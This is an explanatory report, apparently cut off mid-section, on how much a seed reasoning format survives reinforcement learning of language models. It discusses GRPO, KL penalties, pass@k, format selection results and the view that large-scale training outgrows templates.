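# How much the initial prompt format persists in reasoning learned through reinforcement

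## How a reasoning format enters reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before answering. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. They then have that model attempt each of a set of problems many times, and adjust it to make responses like those that reached a correct answer more likely. This second stage is a form of reinforcement learning, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* when the answers are checked automatically.

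Before or during the second stage, developers have to choose a format for the model's responses, such as reasoning between a pair of tags, a numbered plan, or a draft followed by a critique. They can introduce it through an instruction, a set of worked examples, or a small reward for compliance. Any such hand-designed format is a *seed format*. How much of it remains when training ends, and does it limit what training can find? The choice of seed format is mostly a matter of convenience unless the format persists, in which case a sentence or two of prompt might set the style of everything the model writes afterwards, and perhaps the range of problems it can solve.

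### From completing text to solving problems

A base model continues text, so it may follow a bare exam question with another exam question. The first purpose of a prompt here is therefore to get an answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as making base models answer questions instead of continuing the sentence.

Once the model answers, the training loop can start. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source training tool, breaks the loop into four steps. The program samples several responses to each question, scores each response against the others, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and updates the model's weights. It then repeats these steps with the updated model. Researchers call the model in this role the *policy*, a probability distribution over possible responses, and each sampled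 response a *rollout*. For mathematics, a response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches a stored one and 0 otherwise.

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trained a second network, about as large as the first, to estimate how well a response was going. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. If the rollouts for one question earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the *advantage* of rollout i is

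Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take four rollouts, of which only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update then makes the first response more probable and the other three less so, and a clipping rule limits how far any one update can go.

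Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if the correct response began with "Okay, let me see", that phrase is reinforced as strongly as the algebra. Over many questions, a phrase that appears equally often in right and wrong responses is rewarded and penalized about equally, so it need not become more or less common. The four advantages above sum to zero, so a habit that all four rollouts share gets roughly no net push in either direction. When a seed format in the prompt leads every rollout to open in the same way, the algorithm has nothing to compare that opening with, and the answer check creates no pressure to remove it.

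The same arithmetic explains why training needs an occasional success. If all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement cannot improve a policy that never samples a correct response. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters out groups in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong.

Liu and colleagues object that the formula's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They also object to a separate step in the original method that divides each response's contribution by its length. This weakens the penalty on each part of a long wrong response, so wrong responses can grow longer even if the reasoning doesn't improve. Greater length therefore may not indicate a new reasoning style.

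### The KL penalty

The third step of the loop measures how far the model has drifted from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was at the start of reinforcement learning, so that training can penalize the drift. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The training objective subtracts a *KL penalty*, which is this divergence multiplied by β, a number the developers choose.

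For a single token, GRPO estimates the divergence as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. Where the two models agree, ρ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the reference model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and training has raised it to 0.9, the penalty is about 0.14. If training has instead raised a word from 0.01 to 0.5, the penalty is about 2.9, roughly twenty times as large. The penalty is therefore largest for new behavior that the starting model would rarely have produced. Since both models receive the same training prompt, the penalty pulls the policy toward the starting model's behavior under that prompt, including its seed format.

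The strength of the KL penalty, set by the coefficient β, varies widely between recipes. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model whose prompt appears below, DeepSeek-AI set it at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The reference therefore changed about 25 times over 10,400 steps, so the penalty cannot have held the policy very near its starting point. Hugging Face sets β to zero by default and calls leaving the term out common practice. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty came from an earlier kind of training in which a learned model gave the rewards, and that it kept the policy within the range where that model's judgements were reliable. A rule that checks answers is not limited to such a range, so it does not need the penalty for this purpose. The *Reasoning Curriculum* recipe also drops the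 penalty, to encourage exploration. A strong penalty with a fixed reference helps preserve the initial format, so a format's survival under those conditions is weaker evidence of persistence than its survival without a penalty.

### Four ways in

**Pretraining text.** A base model encounters some reasoning formats in its pretraining text, before anyone designs one for it. The web pages and books it is trained on contain textbook solutions, forum answers and commented code, each with its own layout. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-AI's base model had seen a large volume of reasoning traces in its pretraining data, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although staff had not added such material on purpose. Other developers do add it. Liu and colleagues note that the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematical models, included question-and-answer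 pairs from chat data. These layouts are not seed formats themselves, but every seed format draws on habits the model learned from them.

The training prompt is the fixed instruction placed before every question during reinforcement learning. The best-known example is the prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained directly from a base model without first training it on worked examples (a *zero start*). The prompt has four sentences, starting with "A conversation between User and Assistant". In the second, the user asks a question and the assistant solves it. In the third, the assistant works through its reasoning "in the mind" before it gives an answer. The fourth puts the reasoning inside think tags and the answer inside answer tags, and shows the format with the placeholders "reasoning process here" and "answer here". A label for the user, the question, and a label for the assistant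 follow, and the model continues from there.

Most of this prompt constrains markup, including the whole fourth sentence and the two labels. The first two sentences are there to get an answer at all. Only the third concerns the reasoning. It puts the working before the answer, and the words "in the mind" perhaps encourage something like inner speech. The prompt contains no mention of making a plan, checking a result or trying a second approach. DeepSeek-AI describes the constraint as a "structural format" that avoids "content-specific biases". That is mostly fair, but a compulsory thinking stage is not quite neutral, because it rules out answering straight away.

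In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) call the fixed instruction the "prior prompt". Their prompts have a similar structure but differ in what the assistant does first. In one version it "writes required code", in another it "recalls relevant knowledge", and in a third it "lists relevant examples". These instructions affect the reasoning as well as its layout, because writing a program is a way of solving a problem. The tags and the reward for using them also change between versions, so a difference between two of the resulting models cannot be attributed to the instruction alone.

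Liu and colleagues print a version of the DeepSeek template that ends with the opening think tag. Transcripts from a run with this template show the tag at the start of every response, which can mislead a later reader into thinking the model wrote it.

**Cold-start examples.** Developers can also give the model a *cold start* by fine-tuning it on worked solutions before reinforcement begins. These examples can teach the model much more than a prompt does. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, staff began with correct and readable responses from the earlier model. Human annotators rewrote these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote further examples to match, and people checked the output again. The company preferred first-person reasoning that starts by making sense of the problem and later includes reflection and verification. It said it chose this style largely for commercial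 reasons, because users find such text more engaging. The few thousand examples introduced tags, a tone and a procedure for checking work.

**The format reward.** Finally, developers can reward the model for following the format. DeepSeek-AI added a format reward to the accuracy reward and weighted the two equally. The ready-made function in Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* gives 1 if the reasoning sits between think tags and 0 otherwise, whatever the reasoning contains. If the first three of the four rollouts in the earlier example use the tags and the fourth does not, the first three each receive 1 and the fourth receives 0.

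| Rollout | Correct | Tags | Advantage, accuracy reward only | Advantage, accuracy plus format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| 2 | no | yes | −0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | no | yes | −0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | no | no | −0.58 | −1.41 |

The two responses that are wrong but have the tags get no downward push, and only the one without the tags is penalized. The effect is stronger on a question that no rollout gets right, because only the tags separate the rewards. Once all four rollouts have the tags, the format reward adds 1 to each total and to the mean, so it cancels out and the advantages return to +1.73 and −0.58. The format reward then has no effect on the policy until a rollout omits the tags.

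Some developers don't reward format separately. The *Reasoning Curriculum* recipe rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration. Taveekitworachai and colleagues kept a format reward, at half the total, because they found it crucial for well-structured output. Even an accuracy reward usually depends partly on format, because a checker has to find the answer before it can grade it. The model must therefore put the answer somewhere predictable, such as inside a box command. In one of Hugging Face's sample functions, a correct answer outside the box earns no reward.

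### Markup, wording and strategy

"The format survived" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each differs. Suppose pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5, and somebody buys ten items for 38 dollars. How many are notebooks? Here are two formats for the answer.

| Level | Thinking format | Planning format |
|---|---|---|
| Markup | Reasoning between think tags, then answer tags | Reasoning between plan tags, then answer tags |
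| Layout and wording | "Let me call the notebooks n. Then I have 10 − n pens, so 5n + 3(10 − n) = 38, which gives me n = 4." | "1. Let n be the number of notebooks. 2. Write the total cost: 5n + 3(10 − n) = 38. 3. Solve: n = 4." |
| Strategy | Set up an equation and solve it | Set up an equation and solve it |

*Markup* is the machine-readable frame, such as tags, boxes and compulsory headings. *Layout and wording* are how the text inside the frame reads, for example as running prose or numbered steps, in the first person or the imperative, and with or without a "wait" every few lines. *Strategy* is the procedure the model uses to reach the answer. Each of these persists if the trained model still uses it.

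The two columns use the same strategy, though their markup and wording differ. The strategy can just as easily change while the format stays the same. For example, a response could keep the think tags and the chatty first person but replace the equation with a guess and a correction: "Suppose I bought ten pens. That's 30 dollars, so I'm 8 short. Each swap of a pen for a notebook adds 2, so I need four swaps."

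Rewarded tags are therefore poor evidence about strategy. The format reward reinforces them directly, they take only a few tokens, and they are compatible with any procedure. A response with irrelevant text between its think tags would still receive the full format reward. If the tags remain after ten thousand steps, the most likely explanation is that they were rewarded. When the reward checks only tags and answers, it reinforces a problem-solving strategy only through the answers that strategy produces, so a better strategy can replace it while the tags stay the same.

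A program can count how often phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appear, but this measures wording and is an unreliable guide to reflection. A model can write "let me check" and then merely repeat its answer, or it can check a result by substitution without announcing it. To measure strategy, somebody has to read the responses or have a second model classify them, as Taveekitworachai and colleagues did.

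The prompt used at test time also matters. Taveekitworachai and colleagues put the training prompt before every test question as well. This is a sensible way to bring out trained behaviour, but a model that plans when told to plan may only be following the instruction. If the format still appears without the instruction, that is stronger evidence that it has become part of the model.

### What was there before training

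Reinforcement learning acts on the outputs a policy samples, so a habit that is conspicuous at the end of training may have been present but uncommon at the beginning. DeepSeek-AI gives a similar account of its base model, saying that exposure to reasoning traces lets the model generate plausible candidate solutions and that reinforcement learning then selects the good ones.

If a base model works backwards from the goal in 1 response out of 10,000, a researcher who reads fifty transcripts will almost certainly miss it. The R1-Zero run sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, about 5.3 million responses in total, so a habit that rare would appear about 500 times even if training never made it more common. Before claiming that training created a behaviour, researchers need to sample the starting model heavily, with the same prompt and similar questions, and fail to find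 it.

The usual tool for this kind of comparison is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single response succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@16 of about 15% and a pass@100 of about 63%. In practice nobody knows p. Estimating it from a limited sample and putting the estimate into the formula gives results that are too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The standard correction is to draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random choice of k from those n includes at least one of them:

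pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten responses, two of them correct, and k = 5, this gives 1 − 56/252, or about 78%, while the naive formula gives 67%. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the n responses must be independent draws for the same prompt, and n should be reasonably large relative to k. A benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

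Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in a single attempt, and pass@k at large k measures how many it can solve given many attempts. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each 10% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but pass@50 has fallen from over 99% to 50%, because the model no longer uses whatever approach solved the second problem. Pass@k can't be used to identify that approach, because it only counts correct answers, and a lucky guess scores the same as a proof.

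## The view that training selects among formats already present

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that a policy samples. Some researchers conclude from this that the starting model already has several ways of setting out and solving a problem, and that training mainly makes one of them dominant. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the main benefit of training with verifiable rewards to better selection among "existing reasoning patterns". *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning: It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of token positions carry a useful training signal, and that this holds under three training algorithms.

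If this view is right, a seed format matters because it changes the mix of formats the model starts with. A prompt that asks for a numbered plan makes plans common and all other formats rare before the first update. Nearly every seed format will survive if training makes the most common format dominant, but if training favors the most accurate format, a seed format will survive only where it improves accuracy.

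Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that training selects response patterns for their accuracy. They fine-tuned their starting models on between 256 and 1,560 examples to set the layout of the answers, then trained them with PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The tasks were a number puzzle, long arithmetic expressions and hard competition problems. For the puzzle and the competition problems, a second language model sorted the responses into patterns, such as checking each inequality straight away or checking them all at the end. To measure how often a pattern succeeded, they gave the model the opening of a response in that pattern and let it finish. After training, the models used the more successful patterns more often, and on long arithmetic they shifted heavily towards the most successful one. The success rate within a pattern sometimes hardly changed, most clearly on the number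 puzzle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method of sorting responses needs further validation. Their result also concerns strategy more than markup, because the fine-tuning had already fixed the tags.

### A worked example with two formats

Suppose a model answers a question in format A 90% of the time and is right in half of those cases. It uses format B the other 10% of the time and is right in 80% of those cases. Its overall accuracy is 53%. How will training change how often it uses each format?

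One approach is to skip the individual updates and work out which policy would score best on the training objective, which is reward minus the KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting probability of response y, r(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before the division by Z, a β of 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, multiplies the starting probability of a correct response by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and that of a wrong response by 1.

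Out of every 100 starting responses, 45 are correct and in format A, and 8 are correct and in format B. Training almost eliminates the wrong responses and increases all the correct ones by the same factor, so format A ends with 45/53 of the total, or about 85%. Format B gains a little because a larger share of its responses were correct, but it remains the minority format. Lowering β further doesn't change this result because, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, two responses with the same reward keep their starting ratio whatever the value of β.

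This calculation assumes that training can remove every error in format A and leave the format itself alone. Chen and colleagues assume the opposite, that each pattern has a fixed success rate and training can change only how often the model uses it. The optimum then applies to whole formats, with accuracy in place of reward:

π*(f) = π₀(f) · exp(accuracy(f)/β) / Z

At the same β, format A's share is multiplied by e^12.5 and format B's by e^20. B's share grows relative to A's by a factor of e^7.5, or about 1,800, which easily overcomes a nine-to-one disadvantage.

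| | Start | Optimum if errors can vanish within a format | Optimum if accuracy within each format is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of format A | 90% | 85% | 0.5% |
| Share of format B | 10% | 15% | 99.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 53% | 100% | 80% |

With fixed accuracies, the outcome depends heavily on β, the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two options become equally likely when β equals the gap in reward divided by the difference between the logarithms of their starting probabilities. Here that is 0.3/2.2, or about 0.14, and B overtakes A only when β is below this value. Developers usually set β far lower, so in this model the more accurate format ends up ahead almost regardless of its starting probability.

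Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek-AI did, has a similar effect to lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows mathematically that if each of k rounds of training reaches its optimum, and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round, the final policy is the same as after a single round with β/k. In the example, the log-odds of B against A (the logarithm of the ratio of their shares) therefore rise by 0.3/β every round. Even with a very heavy penalty of β = 1, the log-odds would start at −2.2, rise by 0.3 each round and turn positive in the eighth.

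Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a model can learn which pattern to choose far more easily than it can learn to carry a pattern out correctly, but their own measurements only partly support this. Real training presumably does both at once, so the result depends on which happens faster. If the model switches to B before it has learned to avoid errors in A, it stops producing A and gets no more practice at it. If it learns to avoid those errors first, the accuracy gap closes, leaving little pressure to switch to B.

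Both calculations also treat the model as if it faced a single question. Across a training set, an accuracy of 80% might mean that B always solves four-fifths of the questions and never solves the rest. On a question that only B can solve, the optimal policy uses B every time, no matter how common A is on other questions. A trained model could therefore keep several formats for different kinds of problem, much as *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found with strategies.

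### Why a rare format is at a disadvantage

The optimum leaves out how long training takes to reach it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the speed for an idealized learner with no KL penalty, in which every option has its own adjustable parameter and the updates follow exact averages:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

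Here pᵢ is the current share of option i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the average reward. In the two-format example with fixed accuracies, B's accuracy is 27 points above the average and A's is 3 points below it. The log-odds of B against A therefore grow at a rate of 0.10 × 0.27 + 0.90 × 0.03, or 0.054. If B started at 1%, the rate would be about 0.006, roughly a ninth of that. A good format that is rare gains slowly at first because its advantage is multiplied by its share.

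A third format can make matters worse for the most accurate one. Suppose A has 79% of responses at 50% accuracy, C has 20% at 70%, and B has 1% at 80%. The average accuracy is about 54%. The signal for C is 0.20 × 0.157, or 0.031, while the signal for B is 0.01 × 0.257, or 0.0026. The log-odds of C against B therefore rise, even though B is more accurate. B starts to catch up only when C has replaced most of A and the average has risen towards 70%.

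Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training converges quickly if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best, which is always true with only two patterns. If the second-best pattern's success rate is above the overall accuracy, there can be a long delay, and they derive an upper limit on when it ends. That limit can grow faster than exponentially with the ratio of the combined share of all patterns except the second-best to the share of the best. This ratio is 6 in their example of a slow run and 80 in the three-format example, though the real delay may be much shorter than the limit.

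These results assume exact averages, but a real run samples only a few rollouts per question. A format with a 1% share is absent from about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts (0.99¹⁶, unrelated to format A's 85% above). Those groups provide no evidence that the format works better.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often an update misses a rare kind of correct response. If μ is the chance that a rollout is correct, and τ is the chance that it is correct and of the rare kind, then a group of N rollouts changes the policy without containing the rare kind with probability

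(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The two subtracted terms remove groups that are all right or all wrong. Suppose a rare format has a 1% share and 80% accuracy, and a common one has a 99% share and 50% accuracy. The probability that a group has both right and wrong answers, but no right answer in the rare format, is 49% for groups of two, 93% for groups of eight, 88% for groups of 16 and 13% for groups of 256. Pairs often tie, which changes nothing, and very large groups usually include a right answer in the rare format. The risk is greatest for the sizes in between, which are the ones that are practical for developers.

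When an update misses a correct response, it can also make that response less likely. Probabilities add up to 1, so some of the increase for the correct responses that were sampled can come from those that were not. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible responses, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct response rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small part of the correct responses. They caution that the exact sizes at which this happens depend on the starting distribution and don't carry over to language models.

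The 85% figure overstates how isolated a rare format is, because a language model shares its parameters across questions, so a format rewarded on one question can become more common on others. The R1-Zero run sampled 512 responses at each step, so a format with a 1% share would appear about five times per step, enough to provide a weak and noisy signal.

### Formats that work equally well

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simple setting, two equally accurate formats do not both persist through training.

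Their setting is a *bandit*, a standard toy problem named after slot machines. The learner repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a reward. Here K arms are good and always pay 1, and one arm is bad and always pays 0. Each arm i has a parameter θᵢ, and the learner chooses it with probability

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

In this report's terms, the good arms are formats that always lead to the right answer. Dang and colleagues analyze two algorithms: REINFORCE, which samples one arm at a time and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward, and a simplified form of GRPO.

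Dang and colleagues' first theorem covers training without a KL penalty. If the step size is small enough, then with probability 1 the learner eventually chooses a single good arm every time. They first prove that the bad arm's probability falls to zero. Chance then determines which good arm the learner ends up choosing, because sampling a good arm makes it slightly more likely to be sampled again, and nothing pushes the probabilities back towards balance. They show that the odds against the leading arm, (1 − p)/p, shrink on average with every update and can settle only at zero.

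This qualifies the earlier arithmetic on GRPO, in which a phrase equally common in right and wrong responses gets no net push. That holds on average, but random pushes can accumulate, and over a long enough run a model may settle by chance on one of two equally useful phrases. The theorem does not cover how long this takes. Under GRPO it could be very slow, because a group of all-correct rollouts produces no update, so the shares move only when the bad arm appears in the group, which happens less and less often.

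The second theorem, which covers only REINFORCE, adds a KL penalty that ties the learner to its starting policy. If training converges, the good arms keep their starting proportions relative to one another. For example, if three good arms start at 60%, 25% and 5% and a bad arm has the remaining 10%, the final shares among the good arms are about 67%, 28% and 6%. This agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues' result for responses with equal rewards. The penalty prevents collapse, but it does not spread probability more evenly among the good arms. If a seed format leaves the model with little variety among correct responses, this kind of training will not restore it.

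The protection also depends on the good arms being exactly equal. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study strategies with unequal rewards. They count two responses as the same strategy if training that makes either more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both react similarly to updates on other responses. Among correct answers to competition problems from one 7-billion-parameter model, these groups largely matched the methods a reader would recognize. Under assumptions about step size and response length, they prove that GRPO and two of its variants very probably concentrate almost all of the probability for a question on one strategy. A KL penalty fails to prevent this once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β. In the two-format example, a lead of 0.3 with β at 0.04 was enough to give format B 99.5% of the probability.

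### Following formats from pretraining onwards

To test this view on a language model, researchers need to know which formats it started with. For most models they can't, because the developers have not published the pretraining data. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models on mixtures of open datasets. The models had 150 million and 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

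Almost every mixture included two collections of general mathematical text. To these, Zhao and colleagues added different amounts of three sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format:

| Dataset | Size | Format of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million problems | A Python function, always with the same name, that restates the question and returns the result |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between a pair of special tags, then a boxed answer |
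| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary mathematical prose with a boxed answer |

They then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, mostly using PPO. The reward depended only on the answer, not the format. When a response contained code, they ran it and graded the result. To identify the format, a program searched each response for the function name or the tags and counted responses with neither as prose.

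The formats in this experiment came from pretraining text, so they are not seed formats in the strict sense. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 share the broad strategy of writing a program and letting the computer do the arithmetic, but they use different markup and layout. Moving from either to prose also changes the strategy.

With all three datasets in the mixture, the 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass through the training questions, and its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. Over the whole run, the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 responses rose by about 5%, while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

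Training does not always favor the format that was most common at the start. A second mixture combined TinyGSM with four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, and the model trained on it began with 62% of its responses in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's. Within one pass, it had switched to TinyGSM's format. This is strong evidence against the simplest idea of persistence, in which the format a model uses most often at the start becomes the one it always uses.

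Accuracy is a better guide, since the format with the highest starting accuracy became dominant in most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, but not in all. When they doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data again, to eight copies, the model began with a similar split and its TinyGSM responses were still more accurate, but this time it converged on OpenMathInstruct1. It finished with lower accuracy than the model trained on four copies, and its performance declined further near the end, a result they call a failure mode.

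Model size also changed the outcome:

| Model | Solved problems in the mixture | At the start | Dominant format after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | TinyGSM, 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 62%, TinyGSM 28% | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM, 8 × OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar split, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 150M | All three | Mixed | TinyGSM |
| 1B | All three | Prose least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Prose |

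The last row is the hardest to explain with a simple rule, because the format that became dominant was neither the most common nor the most accurate. When the mixture contained four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the larger model also came to use that format more than TinyGSM's, while the smaller model did the opposite on the same data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model is better at solving problems in prose, whereas the smaller one may depend on simple, predictable code.

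Neither version of the two-format calculation accounts for these results. If training could eliminate errors within each format, the final shares would have stayed fairly close to the starting ones, and they didn't. If accuracy within each format were fixed, then with β at 0.001, the usual setting in these runs, an accuracy lead of less than a tenth of a percentage point would overturn a split of 62 to 28, so TinyGSM should have prevailed with eight copies as well as with four. More likely, some formats improve faster than others during training, so starting accuracy is only a rough guide to which format will earn the most reward. Extra pretraining data might make a format easier to improve without making it more common at the start. Zhao and colleagues did not test this directly.

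Separate evidence indicates that accuracy within a format also changes. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model with TinyGSM as its only source of solved problems, so it had little choice of format. After reinforcement on GSM8K, its accuracy on a harder set of competition problems rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. When the training data included all three datasets, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.8%. They used a language model to compare wrong answers from before reinforcement with right answers from after it, and most of the corrected errors were misread questions or faulty algebra and logic. Selection among formats alone does not easily explain these results, unless "format" includes any habit that makes an answer more likely to be right.

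Training also changed small details of format. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first enclosed the restated question in either single or double quotation marks, but during reinforcement learning it settled on one style. Python accepts both, so the choice is unlikely to have affected the answers. This looks like the bandit theorem's collapse onto one of several equally good arms, although the same change would result if one style happened to accompany better code.

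Zhao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. Removing it gave much the same results as the usual value of 0.001. At 0.01, the 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets still responded mostly in the TinyGSM format, but some prose responses remained. Its pass@1 was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and its pass@64 no longer declined. If each format's accuracy were fixed, a ten-point lead with a penalty of 0.01 would multiply the odds in TinyGSM's favor by about 22,000, leaving almost no prose. Since some prose remained, either training had not reached its optimum or prose had become nearly as accurate as TinyGSM.

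GRPO produced the same general pattern as PPO but was less stable. In one run the model seemed about to settle on prose, then switched to TinyGSM, and its accuracy dropped sharply before recovering. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, accuracy collapsed and did not recover. The stronger KL penalty also had less effect under GRPO, and the model still converged on TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their software subtracts the penalty from the reward in PPO but adds it to the loss in GRPO.

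Every dominant format in these experiments came from the pretraining mixture, as the selection view predicts. But the method could hardly have found anything else, because the program counted any response without the two code signatures as prose and so would have missed a new style of prose reasoning. GSM8K problems are also so short and easy that solving them hardly requires a new style.

Starting shares may matter more for a seed format than they did here. Zhao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question, and a format with a 28% share appears in about 93% of groups of eight. If a training prompt makes the model use one format 99% of the time, an alternative with the remaining 1% appears in only about 8% of groups. *Echo Chamber* shows that training can displace a majority format when its rivals are common, but not that it would as easily displace one that a prompt had made almost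 universal.

### Expert iteration

Zhao and colleagues also tried *expert iteration*, a form of self-training. They sampled 64 solutions to each training question, kept the correct ones, removed duplicates and fine-tuned the model on those that remained. They then used the new model to generate the next round of solutions, but fine-tuned the original pretrained model each time.

After three rounds of expert iteration, the 150-million-parameter models had shifted only modestly towards TinyGSM, much less than under PPO with a similar number of training samples. The 1-billion-parameter models showed a similarly mild shift towards prose and OpenMathInstruct code after two rounds. Accuracy was also lower than under PPO. A small model pretrained with eight copies of TinyGSM stayed below 45% on GSM8K after three rounds of expert iteration, but reached almost 60% under PPO.

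Zhao and colleagues suspect that going back to the original model each time preserves the formats. The two-format example suggests another reason. Keeping only the correct responses turns a split of 90 to 10 into one of 85 to 15, the same result as the KL optimum with errors removed. If accuracy within each format stays fixed and fine-tuning reproduces the mix in its data, each round multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Format B then makes up 22% of responses after two rounds and 31% after three, and overtakes A after five. Removing duplicates may slow the change further, because a format that yields many identical solutions loses most of them. PPO, by contrast, updates the model after every batch and samples the next batch from the updated model, so a small shift in format can compound hundreds of times in a single run.

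## The view that large-scale training outgrows its starting format

Zhao and colleagues' largest model had a billion parameters and was trained by reinforcement on grade-school problems. Some researchers expect much larger models, trained for longer on harder problems, to behave differently. In their view, a seed format gives a weak model something to imitate. With enough computation, they argue, reinforcement learning produces better ways of reasoning than any developer would have written down, and the template becomes unnecessary.

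### The bitter lesson

This argument predates reasoning models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, which improves at once but then levels off. Computation meanwhile gets cheaper, and a rival program based on search or learning overtakes it.

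In chess, the methods that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with methods that combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton advises building in only the methods for finding solutions and leaving out "how we think we think".

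A reasoning template fits that phrase rather well, because someone who requires a plan, then a solution, then a critique is describing how they believe they solve problems. If Sutton's pattern holds here, a template should help a small model or a short training run, help less as training grows, and eventually hold the model back.

The analogy is imperfect, because a Go program can learn by self-play from little more than the rules, while a language model has already absorbed human ways of setting out an argument from an enormous stock of human writing before any developer writes a prompt. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) place today's language models in an "era of human data" and look forward to agents that learn mainly from their own experience. They call it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for reasoning, in a passage quoted in TechTalks'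 *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), and suggest that a self-learning system could in principle discover better ones. In this strongest version of the view, training would outgrow human language as well as the template. The evidence so far concerns a weaker version, in which the model still reasons in ordinary language but no longer needs instructions about how to do it.

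### Training a trillion-parameter model

Most of that evidence comes from one project, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The team, mainly from Renmin University of China and the technology company Ant Group, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, about 63 billion of which are active at a time. They used mathematics problems and no human-written reasoning examples. They also trained a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family.

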